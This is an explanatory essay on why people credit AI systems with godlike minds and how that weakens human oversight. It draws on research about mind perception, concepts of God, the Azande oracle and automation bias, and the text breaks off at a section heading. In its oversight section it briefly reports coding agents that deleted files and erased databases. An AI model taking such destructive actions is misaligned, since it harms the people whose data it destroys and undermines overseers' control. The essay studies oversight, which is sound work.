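# Why people attribute godlike minds to AI systems and how that distorts oversight

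## What a godlike mind is and what an overseer has to do

On 3 October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models, and called this "a real safety issue". Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, read the post as veiled criticism of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose co-founder had reportedly been meeting religious leaders to discuss the morals of its models.

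Godlike attribution means crediting an AI system with knowledge, power or goodness beyond what any human has and beyond what the evidence about that system supports. This matters for safety because people still check much of what AI systems produce and do. An overseer is a person whose job is to check a system's output or conduct and to correct or stop it. An overseer who thinks the system cannot be wrong has little reason to check it carefully. Whether many people hold such beliefs, and whether the beliefs change what anyone does, are empirical questions, but they only make sense once we separate the different things "godlike" can mean.

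### Four beliefs

"Godlike" covers at least four beliefs about a system: that it knows everything relevant, that it does not err, that it means well, and that its reasons are beyond human judgement. People can hold one without the others. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. One respondent compared AI to a God because "It knows everything". Another compared it to a deity with more data than any human, but thought such systems "lack the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair for most". A third compared it to an all-knowing fairy godmother who is there to help.

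Knowing everything relevant is different from never erring. A system may hold every record on a patient and still draw the wrong conclusion, while a pocket calculator has no information about the patient and gets the dosage arithmetic right every time. A doctor who thinks the system knows everything relevant will not add what the patient mentioned on the way out, and one who thinks it never errs will not reread its answer.

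Research on trust has long treated goodwill as separate from ability. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises an influential 1995 model that divides the grounds for trusting someone into ability, benevolence and integrity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that an assistant can do what it should, from alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right motives towards the user. In its example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to the user's taste, but its makers have designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may be very good at booking, so checking its competence would not reveal the problem.

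The belief that a system's reasons are beyond human judgement is probably the most awkward of the four for oversight, because it makes the others harder to correct. Someone who thinks a system is infallible can change their mind on seeing a plain mistake, but if they also think its reasons are beyond them, they can decide that the answer only looks wrong to a lesser mind. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) connects this to chain-of-thought, the written-out steps that many models display on the way to an answer. The paper argues that such human-like features make a system appear to have the mental capacities a task calls for, which makes deferring to it seem plausible, sometimes for the wrong reasons. This belief is easy to confuse with a true one, that a system's reasoning can be too long or too technical for an overseer to follow. Even then, the overseer may be able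 to check the answer by running a test or waiting for the outcome.

### Agency and experience

All four are beliefs about something like a mind. Psychologists usually study such beliefs as mind perception, which means attributing a mind to something and judging what that mind can do and feel. Researchers had generally assumed that mind perception ran along a single scale, from less mind to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) examined that assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, using 2,399 online surveys. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters in 78 pairs on one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character they liked more. The characters included a frog, a fetus, a family dog, an adult woman, a sociable robot named Kismet, and God.

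Across the characters, the 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included eleven: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and act, included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. When respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would pain them more to harm, their answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). God was rated high in agency and low in experience.

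People give AI systems a similar but less pronounced profile. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a review of the studies, finds that people attribute some agency and less experience to AI systems, and that agency ratings vary more between systems than experience ratings do. In the 2007 survey, people rated Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old, and its experience about the same as a dead person's. In a later study, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they saw three short prompts with the program's replies.

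Adult humans score high on agency and nobody takes them for infallible, so a high agency score does not by itself show that people attribute a godlike mind. Survey respondents judged which of two characters had more memory or more self-control, so their answers could not show that anyone thought a character's memory was complete. Questionnaires also don't capture everything. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that, for robots, most indirect signs that people perceive a mind do not match what the same people say when asked directly.

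### What overseers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes if necessary, and goes back to monitoring. One of its examples is software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist compares the software's flags with the image and can override them. A senior radiologist audits the decisions afterwards, and a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the software's performance.

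Overseeing an AI system usually involves reviewing outputs, approving actions and investigating warnings. Each task requires a realistic idea of how often the system goes wrong, though for somewhat different reasons.

How closely a reviewer should check an AI's output depends on how often they expect it to be wrong. Nobody can check everything, so people take shortcuts, and a shortcut is only as reliable as the estimate of the error rate behind it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own). Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Some of the 17 found the agents' code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves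 a lot of time, but other researchers have documented code that passes its tests and still does not work. A developer who does not know how often this happens cannot judge whether the time saved is worth the risk.

Mistakes in approving actions are harder to correct afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted files and one that erased databases. Overseers of agents therefore do part of their work in advance. The developers in the interviews set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 40% of fifty-step jobs. An overseer who hears "99% reliable" and approves the whole job has badly misjudged the risk, even without any religious feeling about the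 AI.

The harm from a mistaken expectation is hardest to notice when an overseer is interpreting warnings. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection: the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in, and prior beliefs influence how the overseer reads each cue. Suppose that a certain oddity turns up five times as often in wrong outputs as in right ones. If one output in ten is wrong, the oddity raises the chance of an error to 36%, which is worth checking. An overseer who believes that only one output in a thousand is wrong will put the chance at 0.5% and move on. This overseer reasons correctly from the evidence and dismisses the warning only because the starting belief is wrong.

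Expecting too many errors also causes problems, since the overseer then blocks sound outputs and wastes time on false alarms. The most demanding standard Gaube and colleagues set for oversight requires people to intervene when there are errors and leave good work alone.

The European Union has put part of this into law. The official text of its AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to reach users in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. According to the annotated edition of *Article 14*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

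### Trust, deference and reliance

Trust calibration is how closely a person's belief about a system's reliability matches its actual reliability on the task at hand. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits the term to the automation researchers Lee and See. Calibration concerns belief, which does not always determine behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. Deference is the behaviour of adopting a system's answer in place of one's own judgement, and it is not wrong in itself, since a person does well to defer when the system is right.

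Experimenters use two measures to distinguish good deference from bad. Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of its right advice that they reject. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written drafts, some of which contained errors. Accepting a faulty draft counted as over-reliance, and rejecting an error-free one counted as under-reliance.

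Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A user follows 88 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Over-reliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and under-reliance is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. The user has agreed with the system 96 times, which looks reasonable for a system this good, and finishes with 90 correct answers, 88 from following the system and 2 from catching its errors. The system would have scored the same alone. Because the user caught two mistakes and introduced two others, the checking did not improve accuracy, and a manager who looked only at the final score could not tell.

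Better calibration would not be enough either. A user may correctly believe that the system is right nine times in ten and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Good oversight requires both a realistic expectation of error and some ability to find the errors.

The 80% figure also doesn't show why the user followed the advice. If the user would have given the same wrong answer unaided in 5 of those 8 cases, the advice changed the outcome in only 3. Some researchers therefore count only the cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first. In this example, the user first answered 5 questions correctly that the system got wrong, and kept the right answer on 2 of them, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler approach and ten the stricter one. Researchers don't always use the same denominator for "over-reliance", so percentages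 from different experiments may not be comparable.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research, from which it later spread to medicine. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The 8 wrong answers in the example would be errors of commission if the user accepted them because of too little checking. A radiologist who misses a bleed because the software did not flag it makes an error of omission, which a tally of advice followed and rejected may not count.

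### Inflated compared with what

An attribution is inflated only if it exceeds what a particular system can do on a particular task. The belief "it will not get this wrong" is sound about a calculator doing long division, but false one time in ten about the system in the example. The same model may be nearly perfect at one kind of question and poor at another, which is why *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for describing AI systems one capacity at a time. The standard also changes as systems improve. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people used to an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an update enables it to do. Likewise, a belief that overstated one year's model may be about right for the next. The belief "it means well" is harder to check than a belief about accuracy, because the system or its makers could have motives that a long run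 of helpful answers does not reveal.

There are three competing views on why people trust AI systems as much as they do. The first is that people understand AI much as they understand gods, so they apply the habits of mind they use to think about gods to machines as well. The second is that ordinary habits of judgement, such as saving effort and following a source that has been right before, explain the trust without appeal to religion. The third is that much of the deference is justified, because the systems are often more accurate than the people who defer to them.

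## How people think about the minds of gods

To say that people understand AI much as they understand gods, we need to know how they understand gods. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1990s, and anthropologists have collected evidence for much longer. A god concept is a person's working idea of what a god knows, wants and can do. It may differ from the doctrine the person professes, and much of the research is about this difference.

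### Much agency and little experience

In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, respondents rated both God and the robot Kismet low on experience, but they rated God much higher on agency.

Gray and colleagues linked agency to being a moral agent, who can do right or wrong, and experience to being a moral patient, whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. A being with God's profile has a great deal of responsibility and is almost impossible to hurt.

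The typical respondent was a white Christian with some college education, so the survey mostly shows how people see the Christian God. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, add that the two dimensions may describe how people distinguish dogs, robots and God without describing how they divide up mental life itself. The label "experience" can also mislead. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked 388 North Americans to rate God's capacities one by one. Ratings of joy and pleasure grouped with ratings of thinking and planning, while hunger, fear and embarrassment formed the core of the other group. People who rate God low in experience may therefore mean that God lacks needs and weaknesses, and still believe that God feels joy.

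### Doctrine and working belief

When researchers ask directly, most people describe a God without limits. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) suspected that people give such answers partly because they think they should, and looked for a way to observe the concept of God that people use when they are not thinking about theology. They recruited 52 students of various faiths and none, and asked them to assume that God exists and use their own idea of God. Of the 18 students who completed both parts of the main study, 17 said God knows everything, and 17 said God can do several mental tasks at once.

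These students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, and before long God pushes a rock aside to free him. After each story, the students heard statements and had about two seconds to judge whether each had been in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story does not include this, and a God who can do many things at once could have answered both prayers together. The students accepted such statements 61% of the time. They judged statements about ordinary details correctly 86% of the time, so poor memory alone does not explain the result.

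The stories themselves might have suggested the human limits. To check, Barrett and Keil told another 15 students about Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer of the year 4093 with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth. Uncomp could read minds and work in many places at once. All but one of the students got a perfect score on a quiz about these facts. The students then heard the same stories with Uncomp in God's place. They wrongly remembered human limits about 51% of the time, less often than the students who heard about God. Some still remembered Uncomp moving around, even though they had just been able to say that it couldn't.

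In another experiment, 81 students answered at their own pace with the stories in front of them. The table shows each group's accuracy on the statements about human limits, divided by its accuracy on ordinary details.

| Main character | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, with an instruction to think of God as radically unlike a human | 55.9% |
| God | 62.2% |
| God, after the students had rated God's powers | 76.6% |
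| Three invented beings with godlike powers | 92.5% |

The differences between the top three rows were not statistically significant, so these readers treated God much as they treated Superman. The last row shows that the stories do not force readers to imagine human limits, although that group had an easy test because its members could look up the beings' powers as they answered. The group that had just rated God's powers is the fairest comparison. Its members agreed with most of the same powers and still did worse, which suggests that they already thought of God in more human terms.

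People also add human limits to God without prompting. When 13 new students retold four of the stories in their own words, 26 of the 52 retellings included a human limit that was not in the original. Only two retellings made God's unlimited powers clearer. One student wrote that a jet was so loud that God could not hear the birds.

These experiments were small, with 15 to 17 students in most groups. The stories also describe God looking at things and then finishing looking, which probably encourages readers to imagine a being who lives in time. Barrett and Keil reply that scripture and everyday talk also present God mostly in stories. They conclude that people keep at least two concepts of God for different settings. They also consider the stronger possibility that for some people the theological concept is only a set of words, and that these people always use the humanlike concept when they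 think about God.

Heiphetz and colleagues (2015) reviewed later work and similarly concluded that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when they answer explicitly, but much less when researchers measure their responses indirectly. They offer three explanations that could all be true. People may start from the human mind and adjust too little. They may keep what adults told them in childhood. Or the habit of treating God's mind as humanlike may be a by-product of abilities that evolved for dealing with other people. The first explanation fits Barrett and Keil's results well, since students who first answered questions about God's powers made fewer mistakes in the listening task. Barlev and colleagues (2019) describe a related suggestion that people first form ideas of extraordinary beings by borrowing the concept of a person.

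Religious practice may narrow the gap between what people say they believe about God and how they imagine God when following a story. Shaman, Saide and Richert (2018), in *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God*, questioned 341 people and found that the more religious ones gave God a less human-like mind. An earlier study that they cite had found the opposite, but the two findings may not conflict. The earlier researchers asked about traits such as beliefs, desires and emotions, which almost anyone who believes in a personal God would say God has. Shaman and colleagues asked about specifically human traits, such as being able to forget. They asked people directly about their beliefs, though, so their results don't show whether devout people would also imagine a less human-like God when following Barrett and Keil's stories.

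### Children and omniscience

Studies of children can show which idea comes first. In a common test, a child learns that a cracker box contains rocks and is then asked what someone who has not looked inside will think is in it. Three-year-olds tend to say rocks, but by about five, most children realise that the person will expect crackers.

Lane and colleagues (2014) describe two interpretations of what this means for how children understand God. On the "preparedness" view, young children assume that everyone's beliefs are correct, so they are ready to understand an all-knowing God and only need to learn that people are limited. On the "anthropomorphism" view, which Lane and two colleagues had defended in earlier work, children find extraordinary minds hard to grasp and think of them as human. A three-year-old's claim that God knows about the rocks doesn't favor either view, because the same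 child says that everyone knows about them.

Children who have only just discovered that people can be ignorant offer a useful test of the preparedness view. If they exempt God from ignorance at once, the view gains support. If they think for a while that God would be fooled too, they are treating God as a person. Lane and colleagues' earlier experiments found signs of such a phase. Upbringing also matters. In the studies that Shaman and colleagues review, some children, mostly Christian or unaffiliated, gave God human mental limits, while others, mostly Muslim, did not. A single account of how children come to see God as all-knowing is therefore unlikely to fit all of them.

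### What gods know about

Believers treat a god's knowledge of who stole the money differently from its knowledge of how many pebbles are on a beach, even though an all-knowing god knows both. Purzycki and colleagues (2012) timed people as they answered questions about what God, Santa Claus, a fictional surveillance government, and a race of all-knowing aliens who never interfere would know. People answered questions about socially important knowledge, such as knowledge of someone's wrongdoing, faster than other questions, but only for beings that could punish. The effect did not appear for the aliens, so omniscience alone did not produce it.

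Purzycki followed this with a survey of 88 Christian students in Connecticut and 88 Tyvans, a people in southern Siberia whose traditions include local spirit-masters. According to the British Psychological Society, the Christians first said that their God knows everything, then rated God's knowledge of 50 moral and non-moral matters and gave the moral ones higher ratings. Purzycki expected the same pattern even among people who say that their gods don't care how humans treat each other. In the abstract reprinted in Improbable Research's *Comparative study of the minds of gods* (2013), he concludes that the results support "a moralization bias of gods' minds".

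However, a Christian who gives a lower rating for pebbles may doubt that God knows how many there are, or may think that God knows but has no reason to care. Either way, the idea of omniscience that people use in practice seems to centre on human conduct.

Mental powers also appear to be part of what makes a being seem religious. Swan and Halberstadt (2019), in *The Mickey Mouse problem*, asked people to invent either a religious or a fictional being with five supernatural abilities. Those who invented religious beings gave them more abilities that break the rules of psychology, such as mind-reading, and fewer that break the rules of physics or biology.

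### Goodness and suffering

Most believers expect more good than harm from their god, although a being that watches everyone's conduct and can punish it need not be kind. In Willard and McNamara's study, every group except the non-religious North Americans rated God as more likely to reward than to punish. In Swan and Halberstadt's study, people thought invented religious beings could do more good than fictional ones, but they also rated the religious beings' potential for good and harm as more equal.

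Believers accept that their god sometimes hurts its own people. In *God's mind on morality*, McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021) interviewed 108 Indigenous Fijians (iTaukei), who said that the Christian God punishes people with illness, death, cyclones and drought. Devout people can reconcile such harm with God's goodness if they think the victims deserve it, but suffering that nobody seems to deserve is harder to explain.

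Gray and Wegner (2010) argue that such suffering leads people to God. In their theory, people understand a wrong as something one party does and another suffers, so when there is a victim and no visible culprit, they look for someone who could have done it. *God's in Mississippi, where the gettin' is good*, a Scientific American column on their work, explains that people are dissatisfied with the thought that bad things simply happen. Gray and Wegner call the result the "God of the Moral Gaps", in a passage that Patheos' *Someone to blame when disaster strikes* (2009) quotes. The theory would also explain the one-sided mind that people gave God in the 2007 survey, because the missing party is the one who acts.

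One piece of evidence for the theory is a comparison of US states, which found that belief in God was stronger where people suffered more. This evidence is weak because states differ in many other ways. A better test was an experiment that used a story about a family whose picnic was flooded. People were most inclined to attribute the flood to God when it killed the family and no human had caused it. They were less inclined to when the flood only spoiled lunch, or when a dam worker was to blame.

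This explains why people hold God responsible, but not why they still think God is good. One common answer is that God has a purpose humans cannot see. In *The Divine Projector*, Jackson and Gray open their chapter with a line from the Book of Job: "God is exalted, and we do not know Him". The answer has some force, because a being who knows vastly more than we do would often have reasons we could not work out. Our failure to find a reason is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Philosophers call this position sceptical theism. But if we are too ignorant to count an earthquake against God's goodness, it is hard to see how we could know enough to count a recovery from illness as evidence for it.

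### Whose opinions God holds

Believers tend to think that God agrees with them, even if God's purposes are hard to see. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) compared people's own views with the views they attributed to God and to other people, in national and local samples. The issues included abortion, same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Iraq war, according to Mockingbird's *I like it so God would like it too* (2010). People's own views correlated more strongly with their estimates of God's views than with their estimates of anyone else's.

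We would expect a correlation like this if believers took their opinions from God. To test this, Epley and colleagues changed people's opinions on affirmative action by giving them persuasive arguments for or against it. Those who read the favourable arguments became more likely to say that God favoured it too. Their religious teaching had not changed, so their own view must have influenced the view they attributed to God.

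A brain-scanning study supported the same conclusion. Brain areas associated with thinking about oneself were more active when people reasoned about God's beliefs than when they reasoned about another person's (Bownds, 2010, *God's beliefs as what we want them to be*). The persuasion experiment is stronger evidence, because activity in the same areas does not prove that people reason in the same way. In the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, the researchers compare God's presumed beliefs to a compass that points people further in the direction they already face. They add that God's presumed views may still guide people who are unsure of their own.

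People project more than their opinions onto gods. Jackson and Gray describe a study in which Christians picked the faces that looked more like God to them. The composite image made from younger people's choices looked younger than the one from older people's, and the composite from African Americans' choices had darker skin than the one from white participants'. The Tyvans whom Purzycki interviewed tended to say that their gods cared about their own community's most pressing problems.

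Whole cultures may do something similar. Many iTaukei Fijians believe that nobody can really know another person's mind, and that guessing at it is rude. When they judge a wrong, they give more weight to its outcome and less to the intention behind it than North Americans do. McNamara and colleagues asked whether Christianity, with its interest in the inner life, would change this. They found that iTaukei Christians expect God to emphasise outcomes too, while North Americans and Fijians of Indian descent expect God to emphasise intent. But iTaukei participants expected God to be less strict about outcomes when the researchers first reminded them to think about thoughts.

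### How the Azande explained a failed oracle

Unlike an opinion about the death penalty, a god's prediction can be proved wrong by events. The classic study of how belief survives failed predictions is *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. For important questions, such as whether a wife had been unfaithful or who had bewitched a sick relative, the Azande consulted a poison called *benge*. They gave it to a chicken, asked the poison their question, and read the answer from whether the bird lived or died.

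To check the verdict, a second chicken received the poison with the question reversed. The verdict counted only if one bird died and the other lived. Chance alone would often produce this result. If the poison killed half of all chickens at random, one bird would die and the other would live half the time.

Evans-Pritchard found that the Azande had many explanations ready when the oracle contradicted itself or events proved it wrong. The poison might be too old or of the wrong variety. Someone handling it might have broken a taboo, such as the ban on sex before a consultation. Witchcraft might have interfered, or a ghost might be angry. Each explanation accounted for one failure and left the oracle's authority intact. Several also confirmed other beliefs. For example, the Azande could take a verdict spoiled by witchcraft as further evidence of witches.

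When the Azande suspected a batch of oracle poison, they could test it by asking something absurd, such as whether the questioner would spear the moon that day, and they threw the batch out if the answer was wrong. Evans-Pritchard thought that they reasoned well within their beliefs but had no position outside them from which to doubt the whole system. Asking an absurd question can expose a bad batch, but it can't show that good batches work, because a batch that passes by luck counts as good and one that fails counts as spoiled. Checking that would require recording the verdicts of approved batches and comparing them with what happened, including the cases that already had an explanation.

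The oracle was a procedure, not a god, and Evans-Pritchard's account is based on what he saw and heard rather than on counts of how often people used each excuse. It still shows that a practice can include real tests and be protected from refutation.

### How far the pattern holds

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from North American Christians and students. Elsewhere, gods often know less, are less kind or are more human. Jackson and Gray mention the Hindu god Badi Mata, who attacks children during puberty, and a drunken Chinese war god. Tyvan spirit-masters have special knowledge, but people must be near them to benefit from it. *Religion and Morality*, a review of the evidence, reports that people in the Greek, Roman, Chinese and Hindu classical traditions generally saw their gods as uninterested in human morality. In many traditions, gods watch mainly to check that people perform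 rituals properly.

Fiji allows a closer comparison because people who live near one another there worship several kinds of god. Willard and McNamara questioned 214 Hindu or Muslim Fijians of Indian descent and 77 Christian iTaukei villagers. They asked how God compared with most people on each capacity, because Fijians tended to give God the top score when the question included no comparison.

Both Fijian groups, like the North Americans, rated God's agency above that of humans, but they did not share the North American view that God has little experience. Hindus and Muslims placed God close to humans in basic needs and fears, and the iTaukei Christians gave God more experience than humans have. North Americans and iTaukei villagers who profess the same Christian God therefore attribute rather different minds to him. The iTaukei also rated their ancestor spirits, the Kalou-vu, below humans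 on every measure, so even believers in a supernatural being may not think it has a superior mind.

The interviews by McNamara and colleagues help explain the difference between the two. The villagers believe the Christian God cares about honesty, obedience and cooperation. The Kalou-vu, they say, care almost entirely about ritual and tradition, such as drinking kava and respecting the land and its customs, and punish people for making too much noise or disrespecting the chief.

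The Fijian results are less certain than the North American ones. The items correlated less strongly with one another, perhaps because people were unfamiliar with rating scales, and the iTaukei sample was too small for a separate analysis of the structure of mental capacities. Willard and McNamara describe their study as exploratory. Still, it rules out the idea that people everywhere think of gods as all-knowing, unfeeling and good. The most widespread belief seems to be that gods have minds and can act on the world.

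### Do people believe because they detect agents too readily?

One influential theory tries to explain why belief in such minds is so common. An animal that mistakes a stick for a snake loses only a moment, but failing to notice a real snake can kill it. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that see agents too often. According to the theory, people do this when they hear a rustle or see a shadow with no visible source, and the unseen agents they imagine become spirits and gods. Stewart Guthrie developed a version in which people treat anything ambiguous as human-like until they learn otherwise. The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the proposed mechanism its best-known name, the hyperactive agency detection device.

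Darwin had a similar idea. Jackson and Gray quote his account of a dog that growled at a parasol moving in the wind, apparently because it sensed a strange living thing. They also mention chimpanzees that broke sticks at an approaching storm and monkeys that gave their eagle alarm when leaves fell. These stories are suggestive, but researchers still dispute whether such animals infer a mind behind the movement, and a monkey can give a false alarm without believing a spirit is there.

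Direct tests in humans have given the theory little support. It predicts that frightened people will detect more agents. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) found little sign of this in a series of experiments in which they frightened people and then gave them tasks such as spotting a human figure among moving dots. The theory also implies that people who readily see human traits in things should be more likely to believe in God. Shaman and colleagues cite a study that found no such relation, though it did link belief in God to skill at reasoning about mental states.

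That last result fits a more modest theory. *Perceiving Minds and Gods* argues that people can imagine gods because they can imagine minds, and that this ability both makes belief possible and limits what gods can be like. This theory has better support, including the memory errors that Barrett and Keil found, and it does not require anyone to have mistaken a rustle for a spirit. It does not explain why people believe in only some of the minds they can imagine, and why, for example, they don't pray to Mickey Mouse. Jackson and Gray look for the answer in what people learn from those around them, which would also explain why children in Connecticut and Tyva grow up with different gods.

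## The view that people understand AI much as they understand gods

Anyone who grew up hearing about an unseen mind that knows a great deal already has that idea when they first use a chatbot, whether or not they believe in God. Some claim that people understand AI much as they understand gods, using this idea to fill in what they cannot see about the machine.

This view concerns ordinary thinking, so it could apply to an atheist who asks a chatbot about a tax return. It doesn't require anyone to worship a machine, and attempts at worship have stayed marginal. Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded a church in 2015 to bring about a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence", but *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as short-lived.

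### The argument

1. AI systems resemble gods in ways that are easy to notice. They have no body, they answer at any hour, they seem to know about everything, and they appear able to think and plan but not to feel.
2. When people meet something unfamiliar, they understand it through the closest concept they already have.
3. For a mind like this, the closest concept is that of a god.
4. A concept brings its other assumptions with it. People think of a god as being right and meaning well, so they expect both of an AI system without having seen evidence for either.

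People see AI systems partly as they see gods. They rate AI systems higher on agency than on experience, as they do God. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that people credit Google with a level of agency that only the Christian God shares. Chatbots are also far easier to reach than older sources of superhuman advice, and their users can skip the work of interpreting what they are told. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that ancient Greeks travelled great distances to consult Delphi and had to interpret its ambiguous answers.

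People normally understand new things through old concepts, and this usually works. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird will correctly assume that it lays eggs. The danger is that people choose the concept based on visible features, such as having no body, and then use it to guess at hidden ones, such as accuracy.

It is less obvious that a god is the closest concept people have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes users who see a chatbot as a speaker or companion and expect of it what they expect of other people. People could also compare AI to encyclopedias, calculators or paid experts. A defender of the view can reply that each comparison falls short, because an encyclopedia does not plan, an expert needs sleep and knows one subject, and a friend does not know all of medicine.

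Research on how people imagine gods casts doubt on the last step. When people follow a story, they imagine a God much more limited than the God of doctrine, and anyone who applied that concept to an AI system would expect it to have limits too. In Barrett and Keil's experiments, students attributed human limits to the supercomputer Uncomp less often than to God. The comparison is not quite fair because they had just learned about Uncomp's powers, but people may find it easier to imagine an unlimited computer than an unlimited God. If so, they do not need to borrow the idea of infallibility from religion. The argument works best if people borrow the doctrinal idea of God, which they use when they answer direct questions. It might then explain what people say about AI better than how they use it.

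### Gods and robots in two experiments

The main evidence that the two concepts overlap comes from *God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020). In the first study, 76 psychology students at a French university (average age 19) answered the same questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The students reported knowing little about AI or robots. Spatola and Urbanska adapted the questions from a scale that measures attitudes toward God. Six measured positive attitudes, such as whether the student could trust the entity "to protect you and take care of you", and four measured anger and disappointment, such as whether the student could see it as bad.

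A clustering analysis, which groups the things with the most similar scores, put gods, AI and robots together and humans with animals. Spatola and Urbanska had expected robots to score relatively close to humans, because robots have bodies.

They call this study exploratory, and it has a limitation that matters for oversight. It measured students' feelings about the five entities, but not their beliefs about what each one knows or how often it is wrong. Two entities can also receive similar scores for different reasons. A student who does not believe in God and has never met a robot might give both low marks for taking care of people without thinking their minds are similar.

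In the second study, Spatola and Urbanska tried to avoid relying on deliberate answers. People decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words, some of which were religious and others neutral. Before each string, the experimenters flashed a word that referred to gods, to artificial entities such as robots, or to humans and animals, and masked it so that people would not consciously read it. People recognised religious words faster than neutral ones after words about gods, and also after words about AI and robots.

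This is better evidence, because people can hardly have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It shows that the two ideas are connected in memory, but not that people think the two things are alike. "Bread" speeds up the recognition of "butter", even though people don't expect bread to behave like butter. Headlines about scientists playing God could have linked the words without making anyone think that robots are infallible.

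Both studies also date from before ChatGPT, when few people had much contact with AI. This fits the claim that people use a familiar concept to understand something unfamiliar. It also suggests that people should rely on the concept less as they get to know AI.

### AI and the laws of nature

Jackson and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, the fifth study in their paper, to test whether people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They randomly assigned 1,371 people to read about three advances in either AI or science, on matched topics. The AI group read about ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and connected devices on farms. The science group read about the brain area involved in sign language, vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far each advance was an example of discovering or applying laws of nature.

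The AI advances scored 1.56 points lower than the scientific ones, although readers found the two about equally impressive. Jackson and colleagues warn that being associated with laws of nature is not the same as being constrained by them. They used the indirect question because asking whether AI was godlike might have influenced answers to their other questions, which were about faith.

Their caveat is more serious than it may sound, because photosynthesis is a natural process and ChatGPT is a product. Readers would probably also call a dishwasher a poor example of discovering a law of nature, without meaning that it is supernatural. The experiment did not include a group that read about impressive engineering without AI, so it could not show whether AI is special.

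People who read about AI also scored 0.71 points lower on religious conviction. The gap was 1.05 points among religious readers and a statistically insignificant 0.19 among the rest. The score measured whether readers felt the passage strengthened their conviction and brought them closer to God, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a loss of faith. The gap might also come from the science passages raising scores, since a believer can see God's work more easily in a leaf than in an AI system.

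Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI takes over some of religion's practical jobs, such as helping people through illness or predicting the weather. That would make AI a competitor of God without giving it a godlike mind, just as antibiotics do something for which people once relied on prayer. In a smaller study in the same paper, 76 business executives became more convinced that automation gives humans "superhuman" abilities after attending a day-long seminar on AI. This belief attributes the special powers to humans using AI as a tool.

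### How opacity can give authority

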